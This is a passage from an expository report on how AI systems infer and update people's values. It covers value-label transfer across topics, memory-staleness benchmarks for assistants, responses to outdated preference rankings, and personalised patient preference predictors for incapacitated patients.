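Waiting helps to rule out fatigue and compromises, since both should be temporary, but it requires even more choices, and people make very few in a public consultation. Amber cast three votes in 2020, and a vote counts for this test only if she had to choose between safety and freedom. Even if all three votes counted, she would need to take part in three such consultations to make eight choices. Officials would also have needed dozens of earlier choices to establish that her usual rate was 80%. The test is therefore much better suited to an assistant that someone uses every day, if the choices are clear enough to label.

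### Do value labels carry over to a new subject?

The running test depends on the system correctly identifying which value each choice expresses. If the system infers these values from Amber's comments, a change of topic can cause a false alarm in another way. A model trained to label comments about lockdown may mislabel comments about cameras and record contrary choices that she never made.

Liscio measured this problem with the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, whose tweets cover seven subjects and are labelled for ten moral values. He trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, in several ways and tested it on each subject in turn. The table shows average F1 scores on the subject being tested. The first score gives more weight to common labels, and the second counts every label equally.

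| Training data | Common labels count more | All labels count equally |
|---|---|---|
| None (calls every tweet "nonmoral") | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| The six other subjects | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| The tested subject only | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| The six others, then the tested subject | 0.74 | 0.54 |

Much of what the models learned from tweets on six subjects carried over to a seventh. A model that had seen no labelled tweets on the new subject still did far better than the trivial method, and training on the other six subjects first was particularly helpful for rare values. A model trained this way needed only 10% of the new subject's labelled tweets to match one trained only on 90% of them.

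Models trained on a single subject did much less well on other subjects. They scored 0.53 on the other six, compared with 0.46 for labelling every tweet nonmoral, and their most common error was missing that a tweet expressed a value at all. Amber's officials are closer to this case because they have labelled comments from only one consultation.

Retraining on the new subject also lowered the model's score on the original six from 0.73 to 0.66, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If a system follows people for years, updating its labelling model could therefore make their values appear to change when they haven't. To compare Amber's 2020 and 2022 rankings fairly, the operator should label both sets of comments with the same model.

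To find out what such models learn about each subject, Liscio and his co-workers developed a method called Tomea. It uses a technique called SHAP, which estimates how much each word pushes a model towards a label by comparing the model's predictions with and without the word. This gives each word a score for each moral value. Tomea then takes two models trained on different subjects and compares the scores of the words they have in common:

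distance for one value = Euclidean distance between the two lists of word scores / number of shared words

It combines the distances for the ten values into one overall distance between the two subjects.

The word "equality" strongly signalled fairness in tweets about both Black Lives Matter and All Lives Matter, with scores of 27.7 and 21.9. "Treason" strongly signalled betrayal in the Black Lives Matter tweets (24.6) but only barely in the All Lives Matter tweets (2.6). "Embarrassing" strongly signalled degradation in tweets about the Baltimore protests (27.2) but was irrelevant to it in tweets about Hurricane Sandy (−0.1).

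The greater Tomea's distance between two subjects, the worse a model trained on one did on the other (a correlation of −0.79). This relationship did not hold within two of the seven subjects, both of which had few tweets expressing values. When 159 crowd workers judged which subjects used more similar language for a value, their answers correlated only moderately with Tomea's distances, at about 0.4 on average, ranging from 0.74 for fairness to −0.05 for purity.

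Tomea could not have warned officials in advance about the security cameras, because it needs labelled texts and a trained model for both subjects. It also compares how people write about a value, not how highly they rank it, so people could use entirely different words for safety in the two consultations and still rank it first in both.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Newer language models can label a text from a written definition of a value without training on labelled examples, so they should depend less on the vocabulary of one subject. Repeating Liscio's comparison with a current model would show how much of the gap remains. Better models can't remove all of it, since human annotators also disagree about which value a text expresses.

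### Asking for the missing circumstance

When Amber makes a surprising choice, the most useful thing for the system to learn may be a circumstance it doesn't know about, such as her job in a restaurant. *ClarifyDelphi* (Pyatkin, Hwang et al., 2022) presents a model trained to ask about such circumstances. It builds on Delphi, an earlier model that judges short descriptions of actions as bad, OK or good. Delphi judges only the description, but a missing detail can reverse the right answer. For example, offering someone a cup of coffee is kind, but not if that person is a toddler.

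ClarifyDelphi learns by trial and error which questions bring out such details. It writes a question about the situation, and a second model generates two possible answers, one that supports the usual judgement and one that weakens it. The system merges each answer with the original description, and Delphi judges both results. The reward is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two judgements, which measures how far apart their probabilities are. It is 0 if they are identical and 0.69 if they don't overlap. The probabilities below are invented.

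| Question | Imagined answer | Bad | OK | Good | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who did you offer it to? | A colleague | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.29 |
| | A toddler | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | |
| When did you offer it? | In the morning | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.007 |
| | In the afternoon | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | |

The first question receives about 40 times the reward of the second, so training makes similar questions more common. Pyatkin and colleagues report that human raters found ClarifyDelphi's questions more relevant and informative than those of simpler methods, and more likely to have answers that would change their judgement.

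There is rarely one obvious question to ask. For the training data, five crowd workers each wrote a question about each of 6,425 situations. More than one worker asked exactly the same question in only 10% of the situations. Questions whose answers could either support or weaken a judgement most often began with "why", which fits the Delft researchers' preference for asking people to justify their choices.

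The method would have to change before it could help with Amber, because Delphi represents general moral opinion and the system needs to know which circumstances matter to her. A designer could replace Delphi with a model that predicts Amber's votes, and could reward questions whose answers would change the prediction. But if her ranking is out of date, or her list of values leaves out privacy, the model will choose the wrong questions. It might ask how much crime there is near her home and never ask whether she minds who watches the recordings. Open questions such as "Why did you vote against this?" avoid this problem because they don't depend on the old ranking.

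Liscio proposes storing the answers in a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, that connects circumstances to changes in ranking. If Amber said in 2020 that she put safety first because the hospitals were full, the graph would link full hospitals to that ranking. The system could then check her ranking whenever hospitals filled up or emptied, without waiting for her to make eight surprising choices.

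This is the most promising proposal here for detecting a change in priorities early, because it makes part of that change visible in the inputs. But it is still only a proposal, and the graph would be hard to fill. Amber may mention only one or two circumstances in years of consultations. Filling the gaps with other residents' answers would assume that a circumstance affects everyone in the same way. Her explanation could also be wrong, in which case the system would monitor the hospitals and could miss what actually changed her mind.

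### Can assistants tell that a memory is out of date?

Recent work on AI assistants with long-term memory tests a similar ability, though mostly for facts about the user. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which something a user says invalidates an earlier memory without contradicting it. For example, a user says he cycles to work every day and months later mentions that he has broken his leg. The assistant should stop suggesting cycling routes, although he never said he had stopped cycling.

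The test has 400 such cases, each with three kinds of question. The first asks directly whether the old fact still holds. The second assumes it does, as in a request for a maintenance plan for a bicycle that the user supposedly rides daily. The third is an ordinary request, such as one for a commuting plan, that a good assistant would answer with the injury in mind.

The best existing model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall, while GPT-5.4 got 15.7%. When the old and new statements were about the same thing, such as where the user lives, Gemini correctly answered 92% of the direct questions but only 30% of those that assumed the old fact was still true. When the change was indirect, as with the broken leg, these figures fell to 69% and 14%. Newer models have since replaced both, so current assistants may do better.

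A system may correctly identify an inferred value as outdated when asked directly, but still rely on it when a request assumes it holds. For example, an operator might ask whether Amber's ranking is outdated and get the right answer, then ask the system to "summarise the concerns of safety-minded residents like Amber" and get a summary that treats the old ranking as true.

Chao and colleagues also built a prototype called CupMem that reviews old memories whenever new information arrives. It checks other facts that might depend on the one that changed, much as Liscio's graph would connect circumstances to rankings. It then keeps each memory, marks it as stale, replaces it, or marks the current state as unknown. CupMem raised the score of the small model GPT-4o-mini from 8.7% to 68.0%. On questions that took the old fact for granted, its score rose from 0% to 78% for direct changes and 75%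 for indirect ones. On ordinary requests, CupMem scored 32% for direct changes and 43% for indirect ones, below Gemini 3.1 Pro.

It is much easier to infer that a broken leg rules out cycling than to infer how a person's ranking of values has changed. Two years of restrictions might make one person care more about autonomy and another care more about safety, so a system can't use common sense to work out which memory no longer applies.

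*The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) describes assistants that act on an old memory, such as a user's former "usual airline", even when the current conversation contains the right answer. Assistants also fail to use memories that do apply. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) found that even the best systems acted appropriately on at most two-thirds of the preferences they correctly remembered. In one case, an assistant recorded a peanut allergy and then ignored it when recommending a Thai dish. So if an assistant's advice doesn't reflect a user's stored ranking, the assistant may have failed to apply the ranking rather than detected a change.

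### Preferences applied where they don't belong

A stored preference can be up to date and still be wrong for a particular setting. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants recognise this when writing to other people on a user's behalf. They created ten users, each with five stored style preferences, such as a humorous tone, emojis or a nickname. Ten models then wrote messages for 39 formal situations, such as a letter to a tax official. Human annotators had decided beforehand which preferences suited each situation.

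| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | Suitable preferences applied |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53% | 88% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41% | 87% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 50% |

One assistant signed a message to an insurance agent as "Rambo". All the models could recall the preferences perfectly, so their errors came from misjudging when to use them. Mistral 7B had the lowest error rate in the first column mainly because it applied fewer preferences overall.

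Two model families applied more preferences when they reasoned step by step, including more unsuitable ones. A plain instruction to leave out unsuitable preferences worked much better. With it, the rate at which Gemini 3 Pro applied unsuitable preferences fell from 86% to 13%, while its rate for suitable ones fell only from 89% to 85%. GPT-5.2's rate for unsuitable preferences fell to 22%. This suggests that the models could often distinguish suitable preferences from unsuitable ones, but didn't do so unless instructed.

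*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on questions where some of the user's stored memories came from an unrelated part of life. An irrelevant memory distorted the median model's answer in 53% of cases, with rates ranging from 4% for GPT-5.2 to 91% for a version of Qwen3. These figures exaggerate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that cause failures, and counted a model as failing if even one of three answers was bad. GPT-5.2's results, 4% here and 41% in BenchPreS, also show how much depends on the kind of memory and task.

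Neither test covers value rankings. Humour in a letter to a tax official is an obvious mistake, and Yoon and colleagues deliberately left out cases on which people might disagree. It is much less clear whether Amber's concern for safety during lockdown should count when she asks for advice about a climbing holiday. Only she can say. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) partly addresses this by collecting users' own judgements of when an assistant's use of memory improved a response, instead of assuming a fixed rule.

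### What should a system do after an alarm?

If there are signs that an inferred ranking is outdated, a system can ask the person, lower its confidence in the ranking, discard it, or stop acting on the person's behalf. The downsides of each response depend on whether the ranking is actually outdated.

| Response | If Amber hasn't changed | If she has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask her | She answers a needless question | The system learns her new priorities, if she replies |
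| Widen the uncertainty | Predictions are vaguer for a while | The old ranking keeps some influence |
| Discard the ranking | The system loses a good ranking | It stops using a bad one but has nothing to replace it |
| Stop acting | Useful decisions are delayed | Decisions are delayed, but none rests on outdated values |
| Ignore the alarm | No cost | Decisions follow values she no longer holds |

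Asking is usually the best response, because only asking can distinguish reconsideration from fatigue, a compromise or a new circumstance. The system must ask Amber the reason for her choice, because if it asks her to choose again while she is still tired, it will get another unreliable answer. Frequent questions would also tire her, and being asked about her priorities could lead her to change them.

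If the system can't ask Amber straight away, it can widen its uncertainty, for example by averaging old and new evidence. *Preference-Aware Memory Update for Long-Term LLM Agents* (2025) combines an average of the most recent behaviour with a long-term average in which older behaviour gradually loses weight. If Amber chose safety in one of her last five decisions but 80% of the time over the long term, weighting the two averages equally gives an estimate of 50%. This estimate is sensible while the cause of the change is unknown, but it doesn't describe Amber well, because she may be at 80% or 20% and never at 50%. Marking the value "unknown", as CupMem does, is more accurate because the system stops relying on the old value without inventing a new one.

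The right adjustment depends on why a person's choices changed. Keswani and colleagues point out that giving recent choices more weight suits genuine changes, while methods designed to resist noise suit random ones. Using the wrong method makes things worse. For example, giving recent choices extra weight would make those from one tired evening count for more than years of careful decisions.

A system that discards information too readily can fail to use memories that would help. Pulipaka and colleagues tried giving a model only the memories that closely resembled the user's question. At the strictest setting they tested, the rate at which irrelevant memories affected answers fell from 50% to zero, but the rate at which the model failed to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%. Having a second model select the memories changed both rates less, reducing the first from 50% to 31% and raising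 the second from 19% to 27%.

Stopping makes sense when a mistake would be serious and hard to undo. An assistant can book Amber a quiet restaurant even if it is unsure whether she still prefers quiet ones, but it shouldn't cast a binding vote for her if it is unsure what she would choose. Liscio cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's suggestion that designers build uncertainty into AI agents so that the agents consult people when an action might have unwanted consequences.

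In a public consultation, even a good alarm would miss most changes. Suppose 10,000 residents each make three new choices between safety and freedom, and 1,000 of them have gone from choosing safety 80% of the time to 40%. If the alarm sounds only for residents who choose freedom all three times, it flags about 216 of the 1,000 who changed (0.6³ = 21.6%) and 72 of the 9,000 who didn't (0.2³ = 0.8%). A quarter of the alarms are false, and the system keeps an outdated ranking for the other 784 residents who changed.

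Officials can avoid most of these errors by asking everyone again. The change of subject from lockdown to cameras is reason enough to ask, and the residents are already taking part in the new consultation, so one more question takes each of them a few seconds. A running alarm is more useful for a personal assistant, which makes too many small decisions to ask about each one but records enough of the user's choices to detect a pattern.

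## What happens when a patient can no longer say what they value?

Patients who have lost the capacity to decide can't consent to having their values inferred, correct a wrong label, or report that their values have changed. Doctors and relatives must still choose a treatment, so they have to estimate what the patient valued, with or without a computer's help.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes one such case. S, a married woman of 26, had a cardiac arrest at home. She survived, but lack of oxygen severely damaged her brain. Six months later, tube feeding keeps her alive in a persistent vegetative state. A person in this state may open her eyes but shows no sign of awareness. S left no advance directive, a document in which people record the treatment they would want. Her husband and parents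 strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

### How well do relatives predict?

In many countries, whoever decides for S should use substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into the question of what S would decide in her present circumstances if she could, and the moral claim that this is the right decision to make. If nobody can tell what she would have wanted, the usual alternative is to choose what is best for her.

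Relatives' predictions are only moderately accurate. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates (the people who would decide for them). Patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical scenarios, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time, according to *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than legally assigned next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no significant difference. In the studies that *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reviews, accuracy ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%.

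These percentages can overstate how well surrogates predict patients' wishes, for the same reason that percent agreement can overstate how well annotators agree. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* tested surrogates on four stroke scenarios and found 76.5% agreement with patients overall. In one scenario, nearly all patients wanted a clot-dissolving drug and nearly all surrogates predicted that they would, so agreement was 96% but kappa was only 0.18. In another, kappa was slightly below zero.

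Some surrogates may be deciding what is best for the patient rather than trying to predict the patient's choice. The life-story paper cites a study in which 78% of surrogates focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences. S's husband and parents might likewise be disagreeing about what is best for her, even if both sides talk about what she would have wanted.

### From population data to personal writing

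In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor. Researchers would survey a large sample of the public about hypothetical treatment decisions and record each person's characteristics. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* lists characteristics that correlate with treatment wishes, including age, gender, ethnicity, education and religion. A statistical model would use these correlations to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. It might predict, for example, that most young women with S's background would refuse tube feeding in her condition.

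Critics replied that respecting S requires evidence about S herself. She might belong to the minority who would accept the feeding, and even a correct prediction would not be based on her own reasons. Earp and colleagues proposed the personalised patient preference predictor, or P4, to answer this objection.

To build a P4, developers would fine-tune a general language model, or train it further, on text by or about S. This could include emails, social media posts, medical records and transcripts of conversations with her doctors. Developers could give the most relevant text more weight by repeating it more often during training. Doctors and relatives would then ask the model which treatment S would want, how she would want the decision made (including her family's role in it), and how certain she would be.

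Earp and colleagues also describe versions that use more direct evidence. People could answer questions about treatment while they are well, or make a series of choices that force them to trade one consideration against another. If a patient has already lost capacity, relatives could answer instead. This last version might help a family organise what it knows, but it would also pass the disagreement between S's husband and parents on to the model.

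### What researchers have built and tested

The only working predictor with results from a large sample of real people uses survey data rather than personal writing. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey on health and ageing. It compared a model based on demographic data, a clinical model based on information likely to be in medical records, and a personalised model with more information about individual preferences. Each predicted whether participants would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%.

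That figure is less impressive if most participants gave the same answer. In an earlier analysis of the same Swiss survey, about 65% of respondents wanted resuscitation. If the proportion was similar here, a program that always answered "yes" would have been right about 65% of the time. The models' advantage over partners is better evidence that they could be useful, but it was measured on one yes-or-no question.

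Tests of language models have mostly used simulated patients. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues simulated 50 patients based on real people's choices between cancer treatments. GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, correctly predicted 70.5% of the simulated patients' choices. The researchers compared this with 50% for caregivers, which is well below the 68% in the review of surrogates. In a 2026 follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, GPT-4 predicted 605 simulated patients' choices between donor kidneys with 75.5% to 80.0% accuracy. A statistical model had generated these choices, so they were probably more consistent than those of a frightened patient or a divided family.

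*Incorporating patient values in large language model recommendations* also tested a model with simulated patients. Three experts gave its treatment recommendations average scores of 3.92 out of 5 for medical plausibility and 3.58 for reflecting the patient's documented values. The model already had a description of those values, so it didn't have to infer them from ordinary writing.

The P4 was still untested when its proposers published *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) in April 2026, though they were working on a prototype. The paper also cites a Stanford and Google DeepMind project that used long interviews to simulate 1,052 people, and suggests that accuracy of about 85% would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the project's 85% means that the simulations matched people's answers 85% as often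 as people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people gave the same answer 80% of the time, the simulations' raw accuracy would be 68% (0.85 × 0.80), the same as the surrogates'.

### How accurate would a predictor have to be?

Earp and colleagues first argued that a P4 would need to be only somewhat more accurate than surrogates. Several critics set a higher standard because of the cost, the privacy risks and the authority a computer's answer might have. Biller-Andorno and colleagues argue that a P4 should clearly outperform relatives if it is used to settle disputes between them, which is what S's family would want it for. Even at 70% accuracy, it would be wrong for three patients in ten.

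In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues accept that the case for a P4 is strongest if it is much more accurate than relatives, but argue that one that is only as accurate could still be useful. Some patients have no relatives to ask, and others have relatives who would find the decision less distressing with more evidence. These are good reasons to offer a prediction as evidence, but not to let it settle the disagreement between S's husband and parents.

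Another objection is that relatives who disagree with the prediction may feel they have to prove it wrong. Earp and colleagues reply that families could decline to use a P4 and that people would remain responsible for the decision. Relatives seem to want that control. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates. Twenty-one supported using predictors, but a common view was that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. In a divided family, however, relatives who expect an unwelcome prediction could reject the tool for that reason.

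Ferrario, Göcking and colleagues (2025), in *Patient preference predictors revisited*, give a different reason for caution. No hospital had adopted a predictor in the 18 years since the idea appeared. They attribute this to predictors being designed as more sophisticated advance directives, without regard to the setting, the time available or the people involved. The same general preference may be a poor guide both to an urgent decision after a brain injury and to whether S's feeding should continue six months later.

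### Who can give permission for S?

Before her cardiac arrest, S could have allowed a P4 to use her messages, but few healthy 26-year-olds would think to do so. For patients who gave no advance permission, Earp and colleagues' 2024 paper lists four options without choosing among them: ask a surrogate, use only public information, proceed without permission, or don't proceed. By 2026 they recommend that hospitals at first use a P4 only if the patient or a surrogate explicitly consents to the use of each type of data.

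Asking a surrogate doesn't fully solve the problem. If S's husband must decide as she would have decided, he first has to infer how much she valued privacy. A P4 might be able to predict whether she would object to having her messages read, but it would have to read them to find out. Hypothetical consent created the same circular problem for Amber, but she could resolve it by answering a question.

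The philosopher Jakob Thrane Mainz raises a related objection, that patients may care both which treatment they receive and how others predict their wishes. S might have wanted the most accurate prediction without wanting anyone to use her private messages to make it. Earp and colleagues reply that people who object can decline in advance. That protects people who are asked in time, but it doesn't help S.

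Storing the model on a hospital's own computer would keep her messages from an outside company, but her parents could still see any messages quoted in the model's explanation. Her messages also contain information about friends and relatives who never agreed to the analysis. Searching only for what she wrote about serious illness would therefore be easier to justify than training a model on everything, even if the search found less.

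*From inferring preferences to enabling choice* objects that the patient has not authorised a predicted preference. That is true, so a P4's prediction cannot count as S's consent to treatment or to its withdrawal. Her husband's prediction doesn't count as her consent either, but substituted judgment allows others to decide on evidence about her wishes. The objection therefore doesn't by itself rule out using a P4's prediction as evidence.

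### Nobody can confirm what she meant

Even with permission, relatives might disagree about what her writing shows. Earp and colleagues describe an email in which a man named John says he is sad that a friend's father cannot communicate after a stroke, and that he would never want to be kept alive in a state like that. A P4 could cite the email as a reason to withhold treatment from John.

The email is relevant, but an annotator would have to interpret it. John may value being able to communicate or being independent, or he may mostly have been trying to comfort his friend. His words "like that" could refer to severe disability in general or only to a permanent inability to communicate. If John could answer, one question might settle what he meant. If S had written such an email, her husband and parents would be best placed to interpret it, but they already disagree.

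*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* presents this difficulty as a dilemma. If S wrote clearly about the decision, her family could read what she wrote and wouldn't need a prediction. If she didn't, her writing may be too remote from the decision to support a prediction. The dilemma leaves out a third case, in which relevant remarks are scattered across thousands of messages that no relative has time to read. A search tool built on a language model could find those remarks, which is a much more modest use of the model than predicting S's answer.

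Critics also doubt that a P4 could understand S's reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that relatives don't always understand them either. If a grandfather has said that he would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, his family can follow his wish without knowing the reason for it. This works well when the patient's statement covers the situation, but less well when the model must extend a remark to a new situation, because the reason then determines how far the remark applies. John's email supports refusing treatment in a vegetative state if he cared about communication, but much less so if he was only being kind.

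The model may also fill gaps in S's writing with common opinions from its original training data. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem that better fine-tuning could reduce. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) explains how it might harm marginalised patients. Medical records often document their preferences poorly, and Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders. A model that knew little about such a patient might fall back on what other people prefer. This resembles the problem of outvoted annotators, but the patient cannot point out the mistake.

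Critics also note that people post a polished version of themselves on social media. Earp and colleagues reply that some people are more open online, and that formal discussions about future care can also encourage socially acceptable answers. The second point is fair, but those discussions at least concern the right decision, while a cheerful holiday photograph gives no indication of what the patient thought about tube feeding.

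The philosopher Ben Schwan asks whether a P4 should predict what the patient would actually choose or what best fits her values. Earp and colleagues favour her values. They don't think doctors should withhold intravenous medicine from a patient who would have refused it only because she was terrified of needles. That is sensible, but someone must then decide whether a refusal reflected her values or fear. A P4 that predicts what fits her values is also harder to test, because researchers can compare predictions with people's choices but have no equally clear record of their values.

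### Wishes written in health, decisions made in illness

S wrote her messages when she was healthy. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review by Auriemma and colleagues of studies on patients' treatment wishes. Most patients' wishes were stable over time and through changes in health, but about 30% of patients changed theirs unpredictably.

Changes on that scale could make a predictor much less useful. Suppose it correctly predicts 70% of people's wishes about one treatment, and 30% of those people later reverse their wish, with reversals equally common whether the prediction was right or wrong. It would then be right about 58% of the later wishes (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), including cases where a reversal makes a wrong prediction right. The example is deliberately severe, since a patient who changes one treatment wish may keep the others. Relatives can also miss a change,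 though someone who visits the patient every day is more likely to detect it than a model trained on old emails.

People may also misjudge what life with a serious disability would be like. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which most seriously ill patients rated needing a feeding tube, a breathing tube or care from others as equal to or worse than death. People living with severe disability often give more positive accounts. In 2011, Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues published a survey of members of a French association for people with locked-in syndrome, who are fully aware but almost completely paralysed. Of the 65 respondents, 47 said they were happy and 18 unhappy. Nearly half of the members invited did not reply, so the true proportion who were happy could be quite different.

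This evidence matters most for patients who will be aware of their condition. Someone who once wrote that she would rather die than be paralysed might change her mind after a year of living with paralysis. As far as her doctors can tell, S does not experience her condition, so she cannot adapt to it. If she had a realistic chance of recovering awareness but with severe disabilities, her earlier fear of disability would be a less reliable guide.

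Substituted judgment usually relies on the values the patient held when she was last able to decide. Even if those are the right values to follow, they may have changed between her last relevant message and her cardiac arrest. A P4 could use messages from recent weeks, which are more current than a directive signed years ago, but those messages may be about work and dinner plans and reveal little about the care she would want.

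Ordinary accuracy tests would not reveal most of these problems. Researchers usually ask people who still have decision-making capacity what they would want in hypothetical illnesses, then check whether a predictor matches their answers. A predictor could match every answer and still fail to predict how illness would have changed these people. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people shortly before they lose capacity and, where possible, after they recover it. This would be a better test, though the illness or the recovery may itself have changed what those people want.

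### How the three problems affect one another

Suppose S, at 19, let an app analyse her messages to recommend books, and wrote in one of them that she "couldn't live like" a disabled relative. Both details are invented. Her husband now wants to use the app's profile of her values to decide about the feeding tube. The table compares her position with Amber's.

| Connection between the problems | S | Amber |
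|---|---|---|
| Permission for one context may not cover the next | She allowed book recommendations, not a decision about whether she lives, and cannot extend her permission. | Officials can ask before using her lockdown ranking for security cameras. |
| Resolving an unclear label requires more disclosure | Her family would have to read more private messages or question her friends. | She can explain her remark and choose how much to reveal. |
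| A missed change affects both the label and the permission | By 26 she may have rejected both her remark and her decision to share it. | She may have too, but she can say so if someone asks. |

Because of the second connection, accuracy depends partly on how much privacy someone gives up. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* tested GPT-4 on cancer-treatment choices and found that its accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. In the kidney study, increasing the number of earlier choices from one to five raised accuracy by only 4.5 percentage points. A few well-chosen answers may therefore be more useful than years of messages. Amber can still give those answers, but S cannot, so learning more about S requires searching further into her private life.

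The third connection is the hardest to deal with because the usual safeguards fail together. If nobody notices that S's values changed after she was 19, her family will misread her remark about disability and rely on a permission she might have withdrawn. Checking for such a change would mean reading her later messages, which that permission may not cover. The same can happen to people who can still answer. The officials might keep using Amber's old ranking and permission because neither she nor they have any reason to reconsider them.

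All three connections therefore also hold for people who can still speak for themselves, but a conversation can usually break them. This is a reason to use a predictor before a patient loses capacity. The bioethicists Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggest that a P4 could draft an advance directive for the person to approve or change. One critic, Heidi Mertes, thinks the money would be better spent on advance directives themselves. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of promoting them have had limited success, and a draft might help people who would never start from a blank form.

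If S had reviewed such a draft at 25, she could have refused to let anyone use her messages, corrected the reading of her remark, and explained what she thought about tube feeding. She should have answered the main questions before seeing the model's predictions, since Yun and colleagues' participants sometimes deferred to a model's fluent reasons. She would still have been a healthy woman imagining illness, so she would have needed to review her answers after any serious change in her health or life.
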